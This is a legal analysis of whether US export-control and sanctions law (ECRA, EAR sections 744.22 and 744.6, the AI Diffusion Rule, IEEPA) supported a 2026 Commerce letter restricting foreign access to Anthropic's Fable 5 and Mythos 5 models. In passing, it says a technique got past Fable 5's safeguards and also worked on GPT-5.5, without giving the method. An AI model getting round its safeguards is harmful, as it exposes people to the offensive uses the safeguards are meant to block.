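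On the narrower reading, the agencies must identify a technology before it can be subject to interim controls, because those controls are one of the ways to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". "Interim" would then refer to the period between identifying a technology and finishing a regulation, which can be long because BIS has to write technical definitions. A letter is useful during that period if, for example, a company is about to send the technology to China.

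This reading also gives effect to the rest of the section. If Commerce could identify a technology just by writing to its maker, it could avoid involving the other agencies, considering the three factors and seeking public comment whenever it liked. Akin Gump took a similar view in 2018, telling clients that the government had to give the public notice and a chance to comment before imposing any new control under the section.

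Under the broader reading, BIS can send a letter before it goes through the full process. An interim control is usually a stopgap while that process runs, and the example Congress chose, a notice to one person, is the quickest tool BIS has. Emerging technologies are by definition new to officials, and a power available only after months of meetings and comments would be little use against a dangerous one that required a response within days.

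Commerce can find support for this in the same Akin Gump article, which described interim controls as a broad new power to send letters "before regulations controlling such technologies are promulgated". Its example is a foreign company that plans to use an uncontrolled American technology, "deemed to be" emerging, against US security interests. BIS could stop the transfer to that company without restricting the technology for everyone.

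But a letter sent before the regulation could still come after the identification. The two passages in the article are consistent if officials identify a technology, then send letters where they need to, and then publish a rule. The example doesn't show who has to deem the technology emerging, or how. It also concerns a single transfer to a suspicious buyer, which is far narrower than a license requirement for every foreigner in the world.

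ECRA's text favors requiring the agencies to identify a technology as essential to national security before Commerce controls it. Commerce has a better chance if it accepts that requirement and argues that it has met it. The statute requires a comment period for the identification process, which it calls "ongoing", and doesn't clearly require a new one for each product. Officials could therefore argue that the public had its chance to comment in 2019 and 2020, that the agencies have since treated advanced AI as essential to national security, and that Fable 5 is the latest example. They would need evidence that the agencies made that identification, and a court might doubt that comments from 2020 were much help in assessing a model released in 2026.

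Kessler didn't make this argument at the July hearing. As S&P Global reported it, Kessler's statement that the letter needed no interagency review was about is-informed letters in general. It doesn't explain how Commerce satisfied section 4817(a), which requires the other departments to take part.

Even if Commerce can send a letter before starting the identification process, an "interim" control has to be temporary. Commerce would presumably have to start the process soon after sending the letter, or the control would in effect be permanent. The June 12 letter set no end date, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement before anyone could challenge it on those grounds.

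### What a control under section 4817 can cover

Even a valid identification would have left some questions open, because section 4817 applies only to "technology", while section 4812 covers items of every kind. Akin Gump's lawyers point out that ECRA's definition of technology "includes" information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whereas the EAR's definition "means" such information. BIS could therefore widen its own definition without asking Congress, but it would have to amend the regulation first.

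Under subsection (b)(2), the Secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and "the potential end uses and end users" of the technology when deciding how strict a control should be. At a minimum, the Secretary must require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Commerce can go further, but Lutnick's letter treated Canada like China, and it's hard to tell from such an order whether anyone considered the differences between them.

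Congress also had technology transfers in mind more than sales of finished products. Under subsection (b)(4)(C), the Secretary doesn't have to require a license when an American company sells or licenses a finished item that it "generally makes" available to its customers. Fable 5 was on general sale when the letter arrived, but Anthropic couldn't have won by citing this exception, because it doesn't stop the Secretary from requiring a license. The exception does suggest that lawmakers weren't thinking of a case in which the product itself was the danger.

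Lutnick therefore cited the part of ECRA that requires the most procedure, probably because section 4817, unlike section 744.22, isn't tied to certain countries. Yet Akin Gump argued in 2018 that the administration would have had the same power to control new technologies without section 4817. BIS could already add items to its control list under its general authority, as long as it did so publicly.

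### The control list and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalog of items that need a license for export to some or all destinations. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), a technical description, and the reasons for control. BIS normally describes a class of product rather than naming a manufacturer. In January 2025, for example, it created two entries for biotechnology equipment, covering certain high-end cell analyzers and mass spectrometers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

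That same week, the outgoing Biden administration put AI models on the list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 for the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private, as Anthropic does.

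The entry applied to models trained with more than roughly 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to the Japanese company Timewell. BIS chose a measure of computing power because a developer knows how much it used before anyone has tested what the model can do. But computing power does not directly measure danger, so a model below the threshold could be very good at hacking while one above it could be harmless.

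The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier, countries in the top tier were exempt from licensing, license applicants for the middle tier could expect approval, and those for the bottom tier, which included China, could expect a refusal.

The rule treated remote use of a finished model differently. It addressed cloud services only indirectly. The National Law Review explains that the rule presumed certain rented computing services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an unauthorized export of a model covered by 4E091. BIS was concerned that a Chinese company would train a model on American machines and take the weights to China.

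Fable 5 was a leading model of 2026, so it probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it did, and if BIS had been enforcing the rule in June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a license to send the weights to many countries, but its customers could have kept using the model as before.

### Was the rule still in force?

Nobody was enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule at the time of the Fable 5 episode, but it had not been legally rescinded. Many accounts of the episode wrongly treat it as gone. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Harvard Law Review also says BIS rescinded it, and concludes from this that Commerce was unlikely to control the models through the list.

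The rule took effect in January 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it was dropping the rule. Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But an agency has to publish a new regulation to repeal an existing one, and Commerce hadn't done so when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

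The fullest account is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. It appeared on May 12, exactly a month before the letter. GAO found that Commerce had published two versions of its announcement, calling the rescission "announced" on the web page and "initiated" in the PDF. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

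GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes a new rulemaking. It also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the policy was not a formal rescission. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of the fiscal year in September.

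So on June 12, the control list still had an entry for the weights of advanced closed models. That could help Commerce with its section 4817 problem. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule as "the product of a broad interagency process", and BIS asked for comments on it. Officials could cite the rule as evidence that the government had identified frontier models as a technology that needed control, although their own department had called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

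The same entry could also weaken Commerce's position. Section 4817 is for technologies that don't already fall under certain other controls, and Akin Gump reads this as excluding anything already identified in the export regulations. If that's right and 4E091 covered the weights, they no longer qualified as an emerging technology. Commerce could reply that it was controlling the models and not the weights, but it would then need to explain the difference.

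More directly, Commerce could have announced that it would start enforcing entry 4E091. That would have applied to every developer above the threshold and reversed a policy the administration had advertised for a year. Like any control on weights, it would also have left the public version of Fable 5 running.

### Faster ways to publish a control

To add a new entry for models like Fable 5, BIS would have had to describe the technology rather than just name the product, give its reasons, and decide which countries exports would need a license for. Under section 4813, the Commerce Secretary consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, and under section 4814 those departments help approve the criteria for putting items on the list. Describing the technology would have been the hard part. Computing power is easy to measure but, by itself, wouldn't separate a model with weak safeguards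 from one with strong ones. A test of hacking ability would be closer to what worried officials, but they would have had to choose the test and the cutoff score, and then apply them to Anthropic's competitors as well.

In 2012, BIS created a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that it can't yet classify properly. The Y stands for a letter showing the type of item. According to Akin Gump, BIS can use the category for anything previously uncontrolled that gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", or for any foreign policy reason. The government must then work to get allied countries to adopt the same control within three years. BIS wrote in 2012 that such items would typically be emerging technologies, and Akin Gump regards section 4817 as essentially a statutory version of this procedure.

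The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 to control frontier models once it has worked out which technical features concern it. Developers would then at least know which models were controlled. To use 0Y521 for Fable 5, BIS would have had to find that the model offered a military or intelligence advantage, or that there was a foreign policy reason to control it, and to describe the item publicly. The finding looks easy to make, given what officials were saying about the model's abilities. The description might have told attackers what to look for, though BIS could presumably have described an ability without describing the bypass.

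Both kinds of entry can take effect quickly through an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before taking comments. The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule that took effect on publication, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. BIS didn't have to allow that time. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, so BIS doesn't have to take comments before acting under its general powers. If it relied on section 4817 instead, the dispute over identification would arise again.

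Lutnick's letter came three days after Fable 5's release. The best practical defense of starting with a letter is that writing a careful rule in that time would have been very difficult, even with no legal obstacle. That defense gets weaker each week the letter stays in force. BIS could have sent a short letter about the weights on June 12, published a 0Y521 entry later that month, and taken comments afterward. Neither the letter nor the entry would have covered someone in Vancouver using Fable 5 through a website unless BIS also changed its position on remote access.

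## What does EAR section 744.22 cover, and can it reach every foreign person?

BIS can use section 744.22, the rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence, to require licenses even for sales to countries the section doesn't list, because goods often reach a spy agency through a middleman in another country. This supports Lutnick's position more than some critics allow, but it probably doesn't justify requiring a license for every foreign person.

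Unlike section 4817, Lutnick's other legal ground, section 744.22 requires no interagency process or public comment, which made it much easier to use three days after Fable 5's release.

### The countries and agencies

BIS created the section in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), a rule that implemented ECRA's provisions on foreign military intelligence. The text on the bureau's website, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is marked as last updated in February 2025. BIS was still using the same list of countries in a related section in August 2026.

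Paragraph (a) is a standing ban that applies even if the government hasn't sent the company a letter. A company needs a license to export an item if the company has "knowledge" that the item is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence end use or end user of a listed country. The ban applies to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so it didn't matter whether Fable 5 was on the control list.

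The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those in groups E:1 and E:2. BIS also names agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

A military-intelligence end user is "any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services" or national guard. BIS gives examples such as Russia's GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Units that BIS doesn't name count only inside the listed countries, but the named agencies count "wherever located", so a GRU officer in Vienna is a restricted customer just like one in Moscow.

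Civilian spy agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security, come under section 744.21, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. For China, that section covers only items on a separate list, while for Russia it covers everything subject to the EAR. Treating civilian and military agencies differently is awkward for an order prompted by fears of hacking, because a civilian agency's hackers could do as much damage with Fable 5 as soldiers could.

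The term "military-intelligence end use" is also narrower than it sounds. It means developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing certain military items, or building something into them, in support of a military-intelligence end user. The items are mostly those on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and other military equipment. Using Fable 5 to find a flaw in a hospital's network wouldn't obviously qualify.

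Lutnick didn't name an end use, but Commerce may not have to, because section 744.22 can apply based on either the end use or the end user. If an item might reach the GRU, for example, officials don't have to show what the GRU would do with it.

### From knowledge to risk

Paragraph (a) depends on what the exporter knows, so a company with no reason to suspect its customer can go ahead with a sale.

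Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" when BIS judges that there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in the listed countries. The section doesn't define "unacceptable" or set a standard of proof, and BIS doesn't have to publish its evidence.

Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But Lutnick gave no facts to support his fear of diversion, and Bloomberg concluded that he had given no basis for the restrictions.

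The four House members who wrote to him in June asked for those facts in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the finding and the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators that took part. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether their developers would get letters too.

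Asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global. The center's testers can measure how good a model is at hacking, but the chance that Chinese military intelligence will get hold of it depends on Anthropic's customers, its account checks and what American spies have learned. Commerce hasn't explained publicly how it judged that chance.

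### How is-informed letters work

An is-informed letter is useful when the government knows something the exporter doesn't. For example, officials may have intelligence that a trading company in Hong Kong buys parts for the Chinese military, while the American seller takes it for an ordinary customer. A letter stops the sale without revealing the intelligence to the public or the buyer, and the seller can no longer claim it didn't know about the military link.

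The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send such a letter only under certain provisions, nine of which it lists in its introduction to part 744 of the EAR. Most concern a particular danger, such as nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons or military end users. A company that receives a letter while goods are already on their way has to stop the shipment until it gets a license.

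In its letters to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment, BIS usually warns that the Chinese customer may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security.

The best-known recipient is Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed an immediate license requirement on exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Officials said the chips might be diverted to military users, a reason much like the one Lutnick gave in 2026. BIS published general rules on advanced chips in October 2022.

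Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. In April 2025 it disclosed another letter, which required a license to sell one of them, the H20, to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm HSF Kramer cites the 2025 letter as an example of BIS's growing use of these letters, and warns that they make the rules more volatile.

The Nvidia letters show that BIS can use an is-informed letter to restrict a whole product and not just one suspicious sale, so in that respect they are a decent precedent for June 12. But the letters applied to named destinations, so a company in France could still buy the chips that Nvidia could no longer freely ship to China.

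BIS has also published a notice of this kind that applies to all Americans. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (section 744.6 of the EAR) requires them to get a license to supply or service certain items for advanced chipmaking in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS reasoned that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, without linking each factory to a weapons program.

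Commerce can fairly cite that notice as evidence that it has long read its powers over risk broadly. But the notice is far more precise than Lutnick's letter. BIS listed the equipment and places, exempted clerical work, and excluded most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

### Can the risk justify a worldwide rule?

Section 744.22 restricts exports to the military-intelligence services of about ten countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this use "without precedent", and Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd.

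An unprecedented order can still be lawful, and the wording of paragraph (b) gives Commerce an argument for one. The danger must involve a listed country, but the paragraph doesn't require the licensed export to go there. "Diversion" normally means that goods sent to one customer end up with another. If Chinese military intelligence buys through companies in Singapore, BIS can surely require a license for sales to Singapore.

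The government's strongest argument also relies on the fact that Fable 5 had a huge number of users and Anthropic didn't know who most of them were. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that a customer opens an account with an email address, the company doesn't ask about nationality, and anyone can hide their location with a virtual private network, a service that routes internet traffic through another country.

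Inspectors can't track access to a chatbot the way they can track a shipment of weapons, by tracing serial numbers and visiting the warehouse where it is supposed to be. Anthropic already banned use from China, according to Fortune, but a Chinese officer who appears to be in Toronto would get around both that ban and an order that named only China. On this argument, every foreign account carried some risk of diversion, and Commerce couldn't limit the order to the dangerous accounts because nobody knew which they were.

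The R Street Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, so officials shouldn't have used them on a cloud service.

The government's argument is serious for Fable 5, at least for a short time. It is much weaker for the other people the letter covered. Anthropic had picked the Mythos 5 customers itself, so they weren't anonymous, and neither were its own employees. Anthropic presumably knew which of its engineers were British, and Lutnick gave no reason to think that a British engineer in San Francisco was likely to pass the model to the GRU.

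Anonymity also doesn't explain why the order covered only foreigners. If Anthropic can't identify its users, a rule based on nationality doesn't solve the problem, because someone who can pretend to be Canadian can pretend to be American just as easily. The order blocked disguised foreign spies only because Anthropic cut off Americans too. The R Street Institute also notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

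The word "specific" describes the exports, and Lutnick covered every possible export of two models to every country. Commerce could say that he was specific because he named one company and two models. But if a bare possibility of diversion is enough to cover every export, BIS could require a license for all foreign sales of any popular laptop, because Russian military intelligence can buy one in a shop in Dubai. The list of countries in section 744.22 would then hardly limit anything.

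The section's licensing rules support the same conclusion. An applicant must give BIS "all known information" about the military-intelligence end use or end user. A Canadian hospital that wants help with its billing software has no such information to give. BIS also reviews every application under the section with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to the GRU but very little sense for a sale to the hospital. An applicant could try to overcome the presumption by showing that no spy agency is involved, but Anthropic would have had to do that for an enormous number of customers.

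Other critics doubt that diversion was the real concern. The R Street Institute says the technique used to get past Fable 5's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, the former Commerce adviser, wrote that export control laws are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products", according to Gizmodo.

Section 744.22 doesn't require BIS to treat competitors alike, and officials may have had classified reasons to worry more about Anthropic's models. Commerce's reasoning was also consistent. Axios and Fox Business reported that Lutnick cited new evaluations of "diversion risks" to justify both the partial exemption of June 26 and the withdrawal four days later. Still, if a foreign agency could get the same help from GPT-5.5, it's harder to argue that only Fable 5 poses an unacceptable risk.

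Section 744.22 gives reasonable support to a short emergency order covering unidentified foreign users of Fable 5, if using the model remotely is an export. It gives weak support to an indefinite order that also covered identified customers and staff from friendly countries.

### A letter that would fit

Commerce could have written a narrower letter that evening. In outline, it might have contained:

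- **Items:** the two models, including their weights.
- **Risk:** the agencies that BIS thinks may obtain the models, and how they might do it, with any secret details in a classified annex.
- **Listed countries:** a license requirement for all exports to military-intelligence end users there, and to named agencies and their suspected buyers anywhere in the world.
- **Unidentified customers:** a license requirement for any other foreign customer until Anthropic has checked who they are, where they are based and whether they are buying for someone else.
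- **Exclusions:** identified customers and employees with no known link to a listed agency.
- **Review:** an expiration date after 60 days, unless BIS renews the finding.

Section 744.22 doesn't require an end date, but including one would make the order easier to defend as a response to an emergency. The table shows who would need a license under each letter, assuming remote use counts as an export.

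| Who gets access | Narrower letter | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| A GRU officer in Vienna | License required | License required |
| A Singapore company suspected of buying for Chinese military intelligence | License required | License required |
| An unidentified customer in Canada | License required until checked | License required |
| A Canadian hospital that Anthropic has checked | No license | License required |
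| A British engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | No license | License required |
| An American in Chicago | No license | No license |

On the first night, the two letters might have had much the same effect on the public. Anthropic had no system for checking identities, so it would probably still have switched off Fable 5 for everyone, including the American in Chicago. But it could have left Mythos 5 running for the partners it knew, and its foreign engineers could have kept working on the safeguard.

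The bigger difference would have come later, when customers under the narrower letter could have regained access by proving who they were, without waiting for a license or for Lutnick to change his mind. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the episode to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That suggests the company thought it could do some screening, given time, so the anonymity argument weakens the longer an order lasts.

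A well-funded spy agency could get past identity checks by using forged papers or recruiting an American. It could have gotten around the June 12 letter in the same ways if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

### Restricting the service instead of the export

Section 744.6 of the EAR, which limits what "U.S. persons" may do, gives Commerce a way to avoid the dispute over remote access, because some of its limits apply whether or not an item leaves the country. No US person may "support" a military-intelligence end use or end user in the listed countries without a license from BIS. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit such an end use or end user.

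Running a model for a customer is a service on any ordinary reading. If Anthropic knew that an account belonged to Chinese military intelligence, it would break this rule by answering questions from that account, even if the weights never left California, none of the answers contained controlled technology, and BIS had not sent a letter first.

BIS can also send is-informed letters under section 744.6, and officials only need to think that an activity "could involve" support of the prohibited kind. They could send Anthropic a list of suspicious accounts, resellers and companies and require a license to serve any of them. Such a letter would probably have a stronger legal basis than the one Lutnick sent, because Commerce wouldn't need to argue that a conversation is an export.

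Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give notice to an individual company under section 744.22. The section doesn't apply where another department, such as State or Treasury, already requires a license for the same activity. BIS also left the words "wherever located" out of the section, so a company could argue that serving a GRU officer in Vienna isn't support for an end user in Russia. Commerce would presumably answer that the end user is the GRU itself, which is in Russia.

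Commerce would probably struggle to justify another worldwide ban under section 744.6. Officials could argue that serving any anonymous foreigner "could involve" helping a spy, but the definition of support depends on what the company knows, and a company with millions of unidentified customers doesn't necessarily know that a particular one may benefit the GRU. ECRA's limit to "specific" foreign services is a further obstacle. Lutnick may have passed over section 744.6 because it suits a list of suspects much better than a ban on foreigners in general.

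The statute is nonetheless broader than the regulation. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending section 744.6 to cover support for foreign military users, military production and other intelligence agencies, including civilian ones. In August 2026, the section in force still covered only military intelligence, apart from the rules on weapons and chips. BIS would have to amend the section before using it to stop Anthropic from serving China's Ministry of State Security.

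## Could the President use emergency economic powers under IEEPA?

The President could probably use IEEPA, the emergency statute behind most American sanctions, to stop an American company from running an AI model for foreign customers. Unlike the Commerce Department under the EAR, the President wouldn't have to show that using a model remotely is an export. But Congress excluded information from this power, and most of what a chatbot sends its users is information.

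Officials have used IEEPA to license exports before, in the years when it kept the EAR in force.

### An emergency with a foreign source

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the President can use IEEPA only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the President must declare a national emergency over it. Any new threat requires a new declaration.

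The President can easily declare an emergency. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the first 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of emergencies remain in force, including the first, over the Iranian hostage crisis. The government argued in that case that courts can't review a declaration at all. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the President can veto.

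It is harder to show that the threat comes from abroad, as the statute requires, because Anthropic built Fable 5 in San Francisco and the faulty safeguard was its own. But the statute doesn't require the tool to be foreign, so the President could define the threat as foreign hackers and spies who would use the model against Americans.

In 2015, President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity by people outside the United States. LawAI notes that President Biden later relied on that emergency when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. If that emergency were still in force, a President could try to use it for an AI model too. But the order would have to deal with foreign hacking, and a ban on access by all foreigners would go well beyond that.

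Anthropic could also challenge an IEEPA order under the limit on other purposes. Lutnick withdrew the June controls after Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases. If a President used IEEPA mainly to win similar promises, Anthropic could argue that the order was a bargaining tool and not a response to the declared threat.

### What counts as a foreign interest

Once there is an emergency, section 1702 of the U.S. Code (*Presidential authorities*) gives the President many powers, including the power to regulate, prevent or prohibit the use or transfer of property and transactions involving it. The property must be something "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

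A Canadian subscriber's contract with Anthropic and payments for its service probably satisfy such a broad test. The President can also restrict bank payments in which a foreigner has an interest. This means an order could stop banks from processing foreign customers' subscription payments, even if the order didn't mention the model.

IEEPA's test depends on nationality, so it also covers a French student using the chatbot in Boston. The President would only have to show a transaction in which a French national had an interest, whereas Commerce would have to show a release of technology under the EAR. Read literally, IEEPA could also cover French citizens with green cards, whom the EAR don't treat as foreign persons.

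An American customer's subscription involves no obvious foreign interest. Officials might point to an AI company's foreign shareholders, but that theory would let the President control almost everything a large American company sells at home.

### Treasury's ban on cloud software for Russia

The EAR mostly do not cover services. IEEPA has no such limit, and the Treasury Department has used it to cut off access to software that customers use without receiving a copy.

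Treasury runs sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). In April 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14071, which lets Treasury ban "any category of services" to people in Russia, as OFAC describes it. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024), issued on June 12, banned cloud-based services for software used to manage companies or to design and manufacture products.

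In guidance published with the ban, OFAC (2024) explained that cloud-based services include software that a customer uses over the internet. For example, an American company can't sell a Russian company a subscription to planning software that runs on an American server. BIS had said in 2014 that nearly the same arrangement involves no export of software.

Commerce was preparing rules on exports of the same kinds of software, and Treasury's OFAC described its own ban on remote use as complementing them. If the EAR had already covered remote use, the government would have had much less need for a separate Treasury ban.

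OFAC also dealt with diversion more precisely than Lutnick did. An American company may sell cloud software to a Russian firm's subsidiary in a third country, but not if someone in Russia will ultimately benefit. The seller has to watch for middlemen, but ordinary customers in the third country keep their access.

The ban also covers writing custom software for Russian companies. An American chatbot that writes a program for a Russian firm could arguably break that rule already, although OFAC's examples all involve people doing the work.

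This is a good precedent for restricting a service but a poor one for a sudden worldwide ban. Treasury named the country and the types of software, and gave companies three months to prepare. The restrictions did not cover free public web applications or paid cloud software for medical records. OFAC also reminded companies that information and informational materials are "generally exempt" from IEEPA sanctions, whatever their format.

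### The exemption for information

IEEPA has exempted personal communications since Congress passed it in 1977. The Berman Amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman, added an exemption for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. Congress widened that exemption in 1994 to cover newer media such as CD-ROMs.

Under IEEPA's current text, the President can't regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The protection includes commercial material and applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress's listed examples include publications, films and news wire feeds.

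Congress excluded two categories from the exemption: exports already controlled under two sections of the old export control statute (under one of those sections, only where the control served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy), and acts that the espionage laws prohibit. The first exclusion mattered a great deal while the EAR rested on IEEPA, because officials still needed to require licenses for blueprints of sensitive technology, which are information in the ordinary sense.

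Congress repealed both of those sections in 2018, in the same law that contained ECRA, but left the references to them in IEEPA. A company could argue that the exclusion ended with the repeal. Taken literally, that argument would protect the blueprints from both IEEPA and ECRA, because Congress generally barred Commerce from using ECRA to restrict what IEEPA exempts.

A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by reading the old references as covering the equivalent controls under ECRA. Even then, the exclusion would help the government only with items that Commerce had validly controlled, which might include model weights on the control list but would not include an ordinary answer about French grammar.

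### The TikTok rulings

Rulings from 2020 are the best guide to how courts might apply the exemptions to an online service. In August of that year, President Trump acted against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Officials feared that the Chinese government would use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. Trump relied on an emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873 over foreign technology in American networks. The Commerce Department then banned five kinds of transactions with TikTok, including distributing the app through app stores and hosting it.

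In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it had restricted only deals between businesses, not what users posted. Nichols answered that the posts were informational materials, and that the bans regulated them at least indirectly because they were meant to reduce the number of American users, eventually to zero, and would have that effect. He also treated the app as a "medium of transmission" because it existed mainly to share protected material.

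The rule allows some burdens on information. The government cited *Walsh v. Brady*, in which an appeals court let Treasury restrict travel to Cuba even though this hindered a man's trade in Cuban posters. Nichols distinguished that case because travel had only a loose connection to importing posters.

In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five bans in *Marland v. Trump*, a separate case that TikTok users brought in Pennsylvania. She looked at the effect of the bans, which would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing material with each other and with over 600 million users abroad. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) describes the ruling as protecting personal communications and informational materials from IEEPA restrictions.

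Nichols blocked the four remaining bans in December, in a second opinion also titled *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He rejected the government's argument that the exemption doesn't apply to cyber-espionage, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote "This isn't a hard case" in his blog post *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order*.

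According to an analysis in Lawfare, Nichols based his September ruling on what the statute allows and didn't second-guess the government's security concerns. A President could therefore have good reasons to worry about an AI model and still lose a court challenge under IEEPA.

These were preliminary rulings by two trial judges, so other courts don't have to follow them. They also concerned an app that distributes its users' content, whereas Claude writes its own answers.

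### Do a model and its answers qualify?

An ordinary answer from Fable 5 fits the exemption well. If someone in Toronto asks for an explanation of mortgage law, the text that reaches Canada is information, even if the user paid for it. The President couldn't easily avoid the exemption by banning the subscription instead of the answer, because the exemption also covers indirect restrictions.

The government could reply that a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Harvard Law Review describes the exception in Treasury's sanctions rules as covering "preexisting" informational materials. On that view, a chatbot sells custom work, like a consultant who writes a report for a client, and Treasury can restrict consulting.

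The word "preexisting" isn't in the statute, though. Congress's list of exempt materials includes news wire feeds, whose subscribers pay for stories that haven't been written yet. An AI model's answer exists by the time it leaves Anthropic's server, just as a news story exists by the time it is sent to subscribers.

The exemption is less useful to Anthropic for the work that worried officials most. A model that probes a customer's network or runs programs for the customer is doing more than supplying information, and Treasury's Russia rules treat troubleshooting and custom programming as services. A court could distinguish such services from information and still protect a question about mortgages, but Anthropic would then have to separate the two kinds of use, often within one conversation.

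LawAI says it is uncertain whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers model weights. Weights are information in the broadest sense, and Congress protected CD-ROMs, which can hold any kind of file. But people can't read weights, and a foreign lab would want them to run the model, not to learn what the numbers are. The government could also argue that the exemption excludes some items already under export control. It probably has the better case, though the TikTok rulings don't settle the question.

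The exemption also protects only imports and exports of information, which could matter for foreigners inside the United States. An answer that travels from a server in Oregon to a French student in Boston is neither an import nor an export. The President might therefore have more power under IEEPA over that student than over a user in Paris, which is the reverse of the position under the EAR. The student would have to rely on the First Amendment or on the other exemption.

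That exemption covers any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that doesn't involve "a transfer of anything of value", whether or not the message crosses a border. TikTok's users were sending messages to one another, but a court might decide that a chatbot conversation isn't a personal communication because it has a person at only one end. A paid subscription also looks like a transfer of value. The student's best test case would be a free conversation with a chatbot about a family problem, though it's doubtful that even this would be exempt.

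Harvard Law Review concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis than the EAR for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, largely because of the Berman Amendment. That seems right for a ban on ordinary chatbot use abroad, but it understates the legal basis for an order that covered only model weights and hands-on technical work.

### What the tariff decision changes

On February 20, 2026, four months before Lutnick's letter, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA doesn't let the President impose tariffs. Trump had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. The majority held that a power to regulate doesn't normally include a power to tax, and that Congress mentions tariffs when it wants to allow them.

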